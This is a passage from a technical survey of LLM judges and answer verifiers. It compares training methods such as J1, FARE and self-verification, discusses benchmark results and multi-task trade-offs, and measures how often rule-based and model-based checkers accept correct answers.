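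In a test, the judge picked one of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its choices were right 79.0% of the time. The paper highlights the judge's lead of 25.2 percentage points over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, a scalar reward model that scored 53.8%. The lead was smaller over the best process reward model, which scored 70.2%, and over Qwen3-4B before this training, which scored 72.4%.

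Without Python, the new judge scored 77.4%, which was 1.6 points (eight problems) lower, so most of its gain over Qwen3-4B came from the training and the two-pass procedure. The full procedure used about 8,300 tokens per check, compared with 2,600 for the original model, and took almost three times as long.

### Learning to judge and to solve

A model can also learn to judge its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions to them. Both kinds of training used GRPO for 1,000 steps. Each judging batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not earn reward by always giving the same verdict.

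The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. Across six benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 38.4% after training on judging and 38.9% after training on solving, and the judging version used a quarter as many tokens. The researchers suggest that it learned to recognise when its reasoning needed checking, and so used fewer tokens on empty checks.

*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba, April 2025) first to judge its own and other models' solutions, and then to solve problems. The table compares this approach with three alternatives on five mathematics benchmarks.

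| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 |
| Judging and solving mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 |

Here judging alone barely shortened the answers, unlike in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Duo and colleagues argue that the model should learn to judge before it learns to solve, but the mixed version did just as well on mathematics. Separate stages had a clearer advantage on other subjects, averaging 78.1% accuracy versus 75.0% for the mixed version. All these benchmarks measure solving, so they are not direct evidence of how well the model judges.

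### Is reinforcement learning what makes a good judge?

Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner is the closest test of the training method, because both use Llama models of the same sizes and the same 22,000 pairs. The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly when the two answers are shown in a single order. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model size and subject | Starting model | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (GRPO) |
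|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 62.9 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
| 8B, code | 50.1 | 47.7 | 53.1 |
| 70B, mathematics | 73.1 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| 70B, code | 59.6 | 62.2 | 66.0 |

Reinforcement learning performed best in every row. At 70B, however, DPO already achieved two-thirds of the gain in mathematics. Gains in code were smaller, perhaps because the training pairs included a mathematics set but no coding set.

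The starting model mattered at least as much as the method. Llama-3.3-70B (Meta, December 2024), with no training as a judge, beat the trained 8B judge in both subjects. RM-R1 shows a similar effect with model size held fixed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with a large share of reasoning questions, its 14B judge scored 76.1 when it started from ordinary Qwen2.5 and 81.5 when it started from a version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's (January 2025) reasoning.

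Other comparisons change more than the training method. JudgeLRM's 7B judge beat a fine-tuned version of the same model by 7 points of F1, with both trained on the same set. But in Chen and colleagues' printed example, the fine-tuned judge gives its scores before explaining them. Some of JudgeLRM's advantage may therefore come from reasoning before the verdict, which fine-tuning can also teach.

RM-R1's results support this explanation. Using the same set of about 9,000 examples, Chen and colleagues trained one 32B judge on verdicts alone and another on the teacher's reasoning as well. Without reinforcement learning, the first averaged 76.6 on three benchmarks and the second 79.2. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 81.2, but this stage also used a much larger training set. The judges fine-tuned on the full set learned from verdicts alone in that stage, so the gain could have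 come from reinforcement learning itself or from further practice at writing critiques. The FARE judges instead rely on rejection sampling at a much larger scale.

Imitation did not help on every test. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen2.5-32B from 86.3 to 94.4, and a more detailed prompt raised it to 96.3. Adding imitation before reinforcement learning lowered the score to 95.2.

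The effect of the data is harder to isolate. J1's 70B judge outperformed the 2025 judge DeepSeek-GRM-27B with less than a tenth as many preference pairs, but the two also differ in size, starting model and training method. *Learning to Self-Verify* gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the training task. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by another model. The 1.5B model was right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after reinforcement learning on solving, and 62.3% after reinforcement learning on judging. For the 7B model, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so training on solving produced almost as good a judge. Training on judging may therefore matter less for stronger models, though three small models are too few to establish a trend.

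## Can one judge be trained for many grading tasks?

J1, RM-R1 and J4R were trained mainly to pick the better of two responses. A developer who also wants to find faulty steps, or to compare answers with a key, could train a separate model for each job, but would then have to store, run and update them all. A single judge for all these tasks would cost less to run. It might also be more accurate, if training it to spot errors in one task helps in the others, or less accurate, because the tasks share one set of parameters.

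### Multi-task judges before FARE

Several groups trained judges on many tasks in 2024. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained a family of judges called FLAMe on more than 5 million human judgments from published evaluations of over 100 tasks. After further tuning as a reward model, a 24-billion-parameter version scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4 (January 2024 version) and 84.7% for GPT-4o. Vu and colleagues also found a training method that gave competitive results on RewardBench with 25 times fewer examples, so a judge aimed at one benchmark may not need most of such a collection.

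CompassJudger was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a large set of judgments. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFR-Judge learned pairwise comparison, single ratings and classification together, first by fine-tuning and then by DPO. Xu and colleagues say these broad judges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and criteria, and resist common biases.

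All of these judges learned from fixed collections of text, so the teacher's writing they trained on didn't match their own. Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch, but it takes so much computation that the judges of early 2025 were again trained on small datasets, and mostly for one task. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce designed FARE (October 2025) to combine a large, varied training set with critiques that the judge writes itself. It comes in two sizes, FARE-8B and FARE-20B. The larger uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token.

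### Assembling 2.5 million examples

About 1.4 million of FARE's 2.5 million training examples come from existing datasets. The researchers chose mostly datasets from 2024 or later so that the responses would resemble those of current models. Some of these datasets contain ratings and comparisons by people or leading models. Others are preference sets made for tuning chat models. These pair a preferred response with a rejected one, so they convert directly into pairwise comparisons. Where the questions had objectively right answers, the researchers also used the preferred responses as correct examples for verification and the rejected ones as incorrect examples.

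Xu and colleagues wrote grading instructions by hand for each dataset, following the original annotators' instructions where they existed. This let them reuse data that other groups collected for different purposes. SWERank, for example, is a dataset for training search tools that find the function a programmer needs to edit. The new instructions turn it into a verification task, in which the judge reads a user's request and a function and decides whether the request calls for changing that function. The function counts as correct even if editing it would solve only part of the problem.

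The existing data had few examples of verification, its pairwise comparisons were mostly about chat, and it lacked the harder questions that developers now use to train reasoning models. The researchers filled these gaps with two kinds of synthetic data.

For tool use, they started with correct function calls and used a program to introduce errors, for instance by removing an argument, adding an extra one, giving a number where the function takes text, or breaking the syntax. Each error is a known change to a correct call, so every label is certain. The damaged call can be used alone as an incorrect response or paired with the original.

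For questions with known answers, they used a method they call generate-then-grade. Twelve models from six families, ranging from Ministral-8B to GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025), wrote up to 20 responses to each question, and the researchers graded each response against the known answer. Suppose the question is again to find all real solutions of x² = 5x, and 12 of 20 responses give both roots. That one answer key can supply labels for three tasks:

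| Task | What goes into the example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | One of the 12 right responses and one of the 8 wrong ones | The right response |
| Verification without a reference | Any one of the 20 responses | Correct or incorrect |
| Verification with a reference | Any one of the 20 responses, plus the known answer | Correct or incorrect |

The right and wrong responses could form 12 × 8 = 96 pairs. If the models all get a question right or all get it wrong, it yields no pairs, so the pairwise examples come from questions that are neither very easy nor very hard for them.

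Because the labels depend only on final answers, a judge that rejects a solution with the right roots but a bad argument is counted as wrong in training. For the same reason, generate-then-grade produces no step-level examples, so all of those come from existing mathematics datasets.

The generators are varied because a judge trained on one model's mistakes may learn that model's habits instead of what makes an answer wrong. Singh and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that every judge they tested lost some accuracy on questions it had not seen in training. They also treat the arrival of new response-writing models as a practical problem for deployed judges.

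### Training on its own correct judgments

The full dataset contains verdicts but few critiques, so Xu and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in repeated rounds. They split the data into batches that do not overlap and kept the mix of tasks the same in each, with pairwise comparisons making up 33%. Each round has four stages:

1. The current judge writes four judgments of every input in the batch, at a temperature of 0.9 so that they differ.
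2. A program compares each verdict with the label. If one or more are right, it keeps one of those at random.
3. If all four are wrong, the program discards the input.
4. Supervised fine-tuning updates the judge on the judgments that remain, and the updated judge starts the next batch.

The update maximises Σ log π_θ(y | x) over the judge's parameters θ, where x is an input, y is the judgment kept for it, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the judge generates y given x. Each batch holds 50,000 inputs for FARE-8B and 250,000 for FARE-20B, so 2.5 million examples give about 50 and 10 rounds respectively. Larger batches save time, but the judge trains for longer on text generated by an older version of itself.

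The filter is much looser for some tasks than others. If a judge guesses between two responses, the chance that at least one of four verdicts is right is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A solution with eight steps has nine possible verdicts, including "no error", so the chance drops to about 38%. Critiques with worthless reasoning are therefore much more likely to end up in the pairwise data than in the step-level data.

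Unlike GRPO, this method trains even on cases where all four judgments are right, and it doesn't learn from wrong judgments. Its advantage is that each update is ordinary fine-tuning, which is stable and takes little compute. Xu and colleagues considered reinforcement learning too slow and brittle for millions of examples.

FARE's training method resembles that of *Self-Taught Evaluators*, with two main differences. *Self-Taught Evaluators* restarted its judge from the original parameters before each round of training, while FARE continues from the latest version. *Self-Taught Evaluators* also made its own training pairs from fewer than 25,000 questions with a single fixed generator, a procedure that cannot produce step-level examples.

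FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI, August 2025). FARE-8B needed an extra stage because the finished version of Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, April 2025) is hard to fine-tune further. The researchers instead started from the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, and trained it to imitate correct judgments by Qwen2.5-32B in the first stage only.

### Short verdicts and the order of examples

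The verdict may take up only one or two tokens of a 300-token judgment, so fine-tuning on whole judgments mostly trains the model to reproduce critiques. To put more weight on the decision, Xu and colleagues removed the critique from a share of the examples and changed those prompts to request only a verdict. They tried several shares and measured average performance on five pairwise benchmarks and performance on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first faulty step.

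| Examples without critiques | 8B, pairwise | 8B, ProcessBench | 20B, pairwise | 20B, ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.4 | 52.1 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| 40% | 61.1 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 61.6 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 54.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| 70% | 62.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 | 84.7 |

They chose 40% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger. The table shows no clear trend apart from a slight rise in the smaller model's pairwise scores, and much of the variation may be due to chance.

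In each round, the researchers also sorted the surviving examples from easy to hard, starting with cases where all four judgments were right and ending with those where only one was. With this ordering, the 8B model's ProcessBench score rose from 53.43 to 58.03, while its pairwise average slipped from 61.49 to 61.14. The ProcessBench gain is large, but some of it may be luck too, since scores on that benchmark moved by up to six points in the table above for no obvious reason.

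The effect may be limited to one task because of where that task's cases fall in the sorted list. Guessing rarely gives four correct step numbers, so step-level cases probably gather near the end and pairwise cases near the beginning. The judge would then finish each round by practicing mostly on finding errors in steps. If so, the benefit comes partly from sorting by task, not only by difficulty.

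### Consistent accuracy and the pairwise benchmarks

Consistent accuracy counts a judge as correct on a pair only if it picks the better response in both orders. This distinguishes a judge that always picks the first response from one that guesses at random. If the better response comes first in half the pairs, both judges have an ordinary accuracy of 50%. The judge that always picks the first response has a consistent accuracy of 0%, because it is right in exactly one order for every pair. The judge that guesses is right in both orders for a quarter of the pairs, so its consistent accuracy is 25%.

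Accuracy averaged over the two orders equals consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs where the verdict changes with the order. For the two judges above, that is 0 + 100/2 and 25 + 50/2, which both give 50. A score of 60% is therefore a much better result under consistent accuracy than under ordinary accuracy, so figures for the two measures are not directly comparable.

Xu and colleagues used it for three of their five pairwise benchmarks:

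- **JudgeBench** covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so differences in style give little away.
- **ReasoningJudgeBench**, which came out with J4R, also uses responses by GPT-4o. It adds questions that need several linked facts, reasoning about causes, or specialist knowledge.
- **When2Call** tests decisions about software tools. Each of 300 requests has four candidate replies (a tool call, a direct answer, a follow-up question and a refusal), of which one is right. Pairing the right reply with each of the others gives 900 comparisons.

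The other two, PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, use a single random order. PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs built from existing tests with checkable answers, covering mathematics, science, code, general knowledge and following instructions. RM-Bench has about 4,000 examples in which the responses differ in a small but important point and also vary in style, which might distract a judge.

A judge's score can vary widely between benchmarks. Atla Selene, an 8B judge from early 2025 that was also trained on many tasks, scored 71.9% on RM-Bench but 21.1% on JudgeBench and 12.4% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Both lower scores are below chance, most likely because the order of the responses often decided its verdict.

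FARE's verdicts became more consistent with training. FARE-8B gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 82.3% of pairs on average, up from 72.6% before its training on the 2.5 million examples. FARE-20B reached 82.9%, up from 77.8% for gpt-oss-20B, the model it was trained from. J1 and J4R had improved consistency by changing the reward or the algorithm, whereas FARE improved it mainly through more data, with no term in its training loop that rewards consistency. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, so this figure can only supplement accuracy.

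### Results in October 2025

The table compares both FARE judges with the models they started from and with GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025). VerifyBench tests how well a judge matches answers to a reference.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B after first fine-tuning | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (consistent) | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench (consistent) | 40.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
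| When2Call (consistent) | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| ProcessBench | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench, standard | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| VerifyBench, hard | 72.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

Training improved both models on every benchmark, with the largest gains on ProcessBench and When2Call. The researchers screened the training data for overlap with the tests, but the data included When2Call's own preference pairs, so FARE had been trained on that type of question. Its When2Call score is therefore weaker evidence of how it would judge an unfamiliar kind of tool use.

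FARE-8B's gains also look smaller when compared with the finished version of Qwen3-8B. With its long reasoning mode turned off, that general model scored slightly higher than FARE-8B on PPE Correctness (64.8), RM-Bench (79.9) and standard VerifyBench (94.0). FARE-8B was clearly ahead on ProcessBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, where Qwen3-8B scored 56.7 and 43.6 respectively.

FARE did well for its size against judges that specialize in pairwise comparison. On JudgeBench, FARE-8B scored higher than J1-8B (42.0) and RM-R1-14B (46.9). FARE-20B beat the much larger J1-70B by 4.3 points on JudgeBench, 1.6 on PPE Correctness and 7.8 on RM-Bench. But J1-70B did better on the programming questions in PPE Correctness, scoring 66.0 to FARE-20B's 59.3, even though FARE had trained on code and J1's training data had no coding set.

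GPT-5 matched FARE-20B on ProcessBench but scored more than 20 points higher on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench. GPT-5 ran with medium reasoning effort, while gpt-oss-20B ran with low effort, in keeping with Xu and colleagues' aim of a fast judge. The gap therefore reflects reasoning effort as well as ability.

Taking the majority of 32 judgments from FARE improved results on most parts of PPE Correctness, by up to 3.3 points for FARE-20B. On the programming questions, though, it lowered FARE-20B's score from 59.3 to 57.3, probably because the judge kept making the same mistakes there.

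FARE-20B gave ratings from 1 to 5 reasonably well, although such ratings were a small share of its training data. On two chat benchmarks, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 and 0.62, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.72 and 0.68 for LMUnit-70B, a judge built for detailed evaluation.

### Does the critique improve the verdict?

FARE's training included examples without critiques, so Xu and colleagues could also test it when it gave only a verdict. For FARE-8B, leaving out the critique raised the pairwise average from 66.0 to 69.2 and made almost no difference on ProcessBench (63.5 with a critique, 63.7 without). At this size, the critique seems to have contributed little to the verdict, and it made pairwise results somewhat worse.

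FARE-20B gave a different result. Without a critique, and without the private reasoning that gpt-oss models write before they reply, its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3. Its pairwise average only fell from 72.6 to 72.1, because a rise on When2Call from 76.7 to 89.1 mostly offset drops on all four other benchmarks, whose average fell from 71.6 to 67.9.

The difference may lie in the starting models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20B to reason before answering, so it rarely had to answer without reasoning. FARE-8B started from a base model without that training. The type of decision may also matter. Checking a long solution step by step requires intermediate work, whereas choosing between a tool call and a follow-up question may depend on a quick reading of the request. If a judge accepts prompts both with and without a critique, a developer who needs speed could reasonably drop the critique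 for some tasks and keep it for others.

### Does breadth itself help?

We cannot answer this question from FARE's scores, because Xu and colleagues did not train a single-task version for comparison. Comparing FARE with earlier judges does not isolate the effect of its tasks, because FARE also differs from them in the amount and age of its data, its training method and its starting model.

Specialists still lead among small models on ProcessBench. Two process reward models, ActPRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM, scored 76.0 and 73.5, while FARE-8B scored 63.5. FARE's training data includes the step-level set made for ActPRM, so a lack of good examples probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Process reward models only have to score steps, and Qwen's started from a model that already specialised in mathematics. FARE-8B did score slightly higher than StepWiser-7B, a specialist that writes out its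 reasoning and scored 61.9. FARE-8B was behind StepWiser on the two easier parts of ProcessBench but more than five points ahead on the two harder ones.

FARE-20B beat every process reward model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters that scored 78.3. But gpt-oss-20B, the model FARE-20B was trained from, had already scored 73.9 without training as a judge. On RM-Bench, FARE-20B led J1-70B by 7.8 points, but gpt-oss-20B already led J1-70B by 7.2. The paper stresses FARE-20B's 12.5-point lead over GPT-4o on the hard part of VerifyBench, but gpt-oss-20B came within 1.5 points of FARE-20B there.

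A later version of J1 supports the same conclusion. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B (Alibaba, April 2025) on the same 22,000 pairs as their Llama judges, and it scored 71.4 on JudgeBench, seven points above FARE-20B, which was trained on 2.5 million examples. Before that training, Qwen3-32B had already scored 70.8 in thinking mode.

Three studies test this more closely by training the same model on one task and on several. Whitehouse and colleagues compared three judges, one trained only on pairs, one trained only to score responses separately, and one trained to do both. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen3-VL-30B to answer yes-or-no questions about images on six datasets covering safety, visual quality and whether a picture matches its caption. Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to decide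 whether one response meets a criterion, such as being correct or containing no invented facts, and then added pairwise comparisons on the same criterion.

| Comparison | One task | Several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J1, pairs in one order (PPE Correctness) | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| J1, pairs right in both orders | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| J1, responses scored separately | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning, average of six tasks | 78.2 | 79.9 |
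| Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning, average of six tasks | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Zangooei and colleagues, average of six criteria | 87.9 | 90.4 |

The J1 comparison is the most relevant to mathematics and code. Both tasks use the same labelled pairs, so the broader judge saw no new questions, yet it improved by one to two points whichever way it judged. The result is harder to interpret because the broader judge compares two responses by giving each a score, while the judge trained only on pairs names a winner. The broader judge also changed its verdict more often when the order of the responses changed, in 17.0% of pairs compared with 14.5%.

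In Wu and colleagues' study, combined fine-tuning won on four of the six datasets. Three of those four were ratings of naturalness, technical quality and rationality from the same benchmark. These tasks are closely related, so one would expect training on one to help with the others. Under reinforcement learning, the combined judge won on only three datasets and lost on the other three, although the paper describes this result more favorably.

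The combined judges were also tested on pairs of images, a format absent from training. On safety, the fine-tuned judge scored 49.4, well below the untrained model's 73.1, while the judge trained by reinforcement learning scored 82.2. A judge can therefore learn many subjects and still fail when the form of the question changes. Reinforcement learning may explain the better result, but that judge also reasoned before answering. The test included no judge trained on a single task, so it cannot show that training on many tasks helped.

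### Why a second task might help or hurt

Zangooei and colleagues give a mathematical account of what happens when two tasks share a model. It is simplest for a single parameter. Let θ₁ be the value that suits judging one response at a time, and θ₂ the value that suits pairwise comparison. Let h₁ and h₂ be the curvatures, which measure how quickly each task's loss rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. If a share w of the training data belongs to the first task, joint training settles near

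θ = (w h₁ θ₁ + (1 − w) h₂ θ₂) / (w h₁ + (1 − w) h₂)

Suppose θ₁ is 0, θ₂ is 1 and the data is split evenly. If the first task is nine times as sensitive to this parameter (h₁ = 9, h₂ = 1), the parameter ends up at 0.1, close to the value that task needs. If the sensitivities are swapped, so that the pairwise task is the more sensitive one (h₁ = 1, h₂ = 9), it ends up at 0.9. The tasks conflict only when both are sensitive to the same parameter and need different values. The formula is an approximation that holds near the starting model, and a real model has billions of parameters that interact.

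The alternative is to train two specialists and average their parameters. With equal weights, that gives 0.5 in both cases, whatever the sensitivities. Prometheus 2 is a 2024 judge for ratings and pairwise comparisons, and its developers nevertheless found that averaging worked better than joint training. Zangooei and colleagues attribute this to the two specialists having learned from separate datasets. Their best parameters therefore probably lay far apart, and averaging cancelled some of the random error in each.

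Their own method uses closely related tasks. For each labelled response, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a version that changes as little as possible but should receive the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the pair enters the training set only if R1 reaches the intended verdict both times. For example, two solutions to x² = 5x might be identical except that one omits the root x = 0. Training on such pairs shows the judge which difference decides the label.

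Training jointly on these pairs and single responses beat training on single responses alone for all six criteria. Averaging two specialists scored lower than joint training, at 86.6. A judge trained only on the pairs scored 75.9, against 74.5 for the untrained model, so skill at comparing responses did not transfer by itself to judging single ones. The 2.5-point gain from joint training comes from both the new responses and the new task, so a developer might get part of it by adding the rewritten responses as single examples.

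FARE's data has some of this structure, since generate-then-grade uses the same responses for both pairs and single verifications. But its right and wrong responses come from different attempts and may differ in many ways besides the error. Its step-level and tool-use examples come from other sources, and the three comparisons offer little guidance for those.

### Broader instructions instead of broader training

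In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled data to train a reward model that gives reasons for its preferences. They report that it adapts to many tasks with little or no further tuning. Other groups have tried to make judges work on more tasks by writing new criteria for each question.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained one 4B model to write such criteria and another to apply them. The criteria are either hard rules, such as a word limit, or qualities that a response can have to varying degrees. The judge can run Python to check anything a program can count. A response's score is the number of hard rules it meets plus a fraction below 1 for the other qualities, so those qualities can't make up for a broken rule. Their tests also show that a pairwise judge's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. One 32B version of RM-R1 was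 right on 95.3% of RewardBench's chat pairs but only 60.4% of pairs where the better response depended on following exact instructions.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not train the judge. It has gpt-oss-20B, FARE-20B's starting model, write criteria from the viewpoints of a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, and then mark each response against the combined list. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 54.3% with criteria from a single viewpoint, 67.7% when the model also saw a sample answer while writing them, and 74.0% with all five viewpoints and a sample answer. These figures are not comparable with FARE's consistent accuracy, because the judge marks each response separately. The method is also much slower. With five viewpoints, three to seven criteria from each, and one call per criterion for each response, judging a pair would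 take 30 to 70 calls if no duplicate criteria were removed, while FARE needs one.

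## How does a judge decide whether an answer matches a reference?

A judge that has a reference answer must be able to recognise the same answer in a different form, but it doesn't have to solve the problem.

| The question asks for | Reference | Response | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An angle | 90° | 0.5π | Yes, in radians |
| A length of time | 3 hours | 180 minutes | Yes |
| The work done in pushing a box | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m | Yes, a joule is a newton-metre |
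| All real solutions of x² = 5x | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | Yes, the order is irrelevant |
| All real solutions of x² = 5x | 0, 5 | 5 | No, one part is missing |
| The next two terms of 2, 3, 5 | 8, 13 | 13, 8 | No, the order matters |
| The simplest form of 6/8 | 3/4 | 6/8 | No, although the values are equal |

The last four rows show that the judge has to read the question as well as the two answers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 30 recurring patterns that cause mistakes, many of which depend on the question. For example, an equivalent but unsimplified formula should fail if the question asked for a simplified one. If the reference lists several acceptable answers and the question asks for only one, a response that gives any of them should pass.

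### What a rule-based checker does

The cheapest way to compare answers is with a fixed program. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, describe the job in three steps.

1. **Extract.** The program finds the candidate answers in the response and picks one. Formally, it picks the candidate a with the highest score S(a, q), where S measures how well a fits the question q. In practice the rule is usually crude, such as taking whatever follows "The answer is".
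2. **Normalise.** It rewrites the extracted answer and the reference in a standard form, which can involve repairing small typing errors, unifying notation, simplifying the algebra and converting units.
3. **Compare.** It accepts the response if the two standard forms are identical.

Suppose the reference is 1/√2 and the response ends with "The answer is √2/2". A program that only compares text rejects this correct answer because the strings differ, while one that can do algebra reduces both to the same expression and accepts it.

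Each step can fail. The program may extract the wrong answer from a long response that contains several intermediate results or an answer the model later withdraws. Normalising rules seldom cover ordinary language, so "one hundred" may not match 100. The program compares the answers without using the question, so it can't determine whether the order of items in an answer matters. Developers can add rules for each new case, but different subjects need different rules.

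### How often rules reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured these failures in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using four sets of mathematics problems that developers use for reinforcement learning. They took 1,000 problems from each set and collected 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) then labelled each extracted answer as equivalent to the reference or not. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth dataset, which covers general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's κ of 0.93).

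The researchers tested three widely used checkers. The one supplied with VERL, a training toolkit, mostly compares text. Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify can also interpret LaTeX, the code models use to write formulas. The table gives each checker's true acceptance rate, which the paper calls recall, on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025).

| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
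|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The rule-based checkers had precision of about 99% or higher in every test, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly correct. The paper's main figure, that rules reject 14% of correct answers, applies only to the VERL checker. The other two checkers rejected 7% to 8% of correct answers, probably because they can interpret formulas.

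The rules did worse on answers from stronger models. Math-Verify accepted on average 92% of correct answers from two models that reason at length, and a larger share from two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve, whose answers are harder for rules to match. A benchmark graded by rules may therefore understate a strong model's lead.

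The checkers rejected a much larger share of right answers outside mathematics. On the general science questions, the VERL checker accepted 35% of right answers, Math-Verify 47% and Qwen-Math 58%.

### Consulting a model only when the rules reject

Since the rules seldom pass a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues let their acceptances stand and send only the rejected answers to a language model. If the rules accept a share a of right answers, and the model accepts a share b of the right answers they miss, the hybrid's true acceptance rate is

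a + (1 − a) × b

On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify accepts 87.7% of right answers, and a trained matcher called General-Verifier recovers about 84% of the rest. A hybrid of the two should therefore accept 0.877 + 0.123 × 0.84, or about 98%, of right answers, which is close to the measured 97.6%. The hybrid rejects a wrong answer only if both the rules and the model reject it, so it accepts at least as many wrong answers as the rules alone.

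Models differ in how many wrongly rejected answers they recover and how many wrong answers they let through. Of every 100 answers that Math-Verify rejected, roughly 17 were right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has no special training for the task, would recover about 8 of those 17 and let through about 4 wrong answers. General-Verifier, which has the same number of parameters, would recover about 15 and let through fewer than 2.

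The next table averages the results over the four mathematics datasets.

| Model | True acceptance, model alone | True acceptance, with Math-Verify | Precision, with Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Math-Verify only) | – | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.1% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| General-Verifier | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The untrained model did much worse than the rules on its own, because small models sometimes reason their way to rejecting an obvious match. The hybrids settle those easy cases with rules first, which also avoids running the model on them. These figures come from a fixed set of answers. When Huang and colleagues used such hybrids to train other models, the more accurate matcher was not always the safer one.

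### Models trained to match answers

Three groups published specialised matchers between April and August 2025.

| Matcher | Size in parameters | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 0.5 to 32 billion (14 models) | 43,204 examples | Correct or incorrect, with no critique |
| General-Verifier | 1.5 billion | Answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash, with its verdicts on them | Reasoning, then true or false |
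| CompassVerifier | 3, 7 and 32 billion | 96,832 examples | Correct, incorrect or invalid |

For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses by 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled every example twice. People checked all the test examples, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels differed. To teach the matcher that form doesn't matter, the researchers rewrote each mathematical reference in three to five equivalent ways and varied the sentence that presents the answer.

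The 7B version was right on 97.5% of the main test and on 96.4% of a second test drawn from benchmarks it wasn't trained on. GPT-4o, prompted to give only a verdict, scored 96.4% and 96.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised the cost of the main test from $13 to $20 and changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, up on one test and down on the other.

The models did worse on mathematics from unfamiliar benchmarks. F1 (here the harmonic mean of precision and true acceptance) fell from 93.7% to 80.0% for the 0.5B model and from 95.9% to 87.9% for the 7B model. The 7B model's accuracy on the second mathematics set was still 94.9%, because most of the answers in it were wrong and easy to reject.

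In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models on physics, chemistry and finance as well as mathematics. Gemini 2.0 could have graded the answers but was too expensive to run throughout training, so they trained a small model, General-Verifier, to imitate its judgments. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, General-Verifier accepted 78.7% and a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%.

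This test covers only false rejections, so a matcher that accepted everything would have scored 100%. It also counts Gemini's mistakes as correct. The results of Huang and colleagues are better evidence for General-Verifier because they include wrong answers, and people had partly checked the labels.

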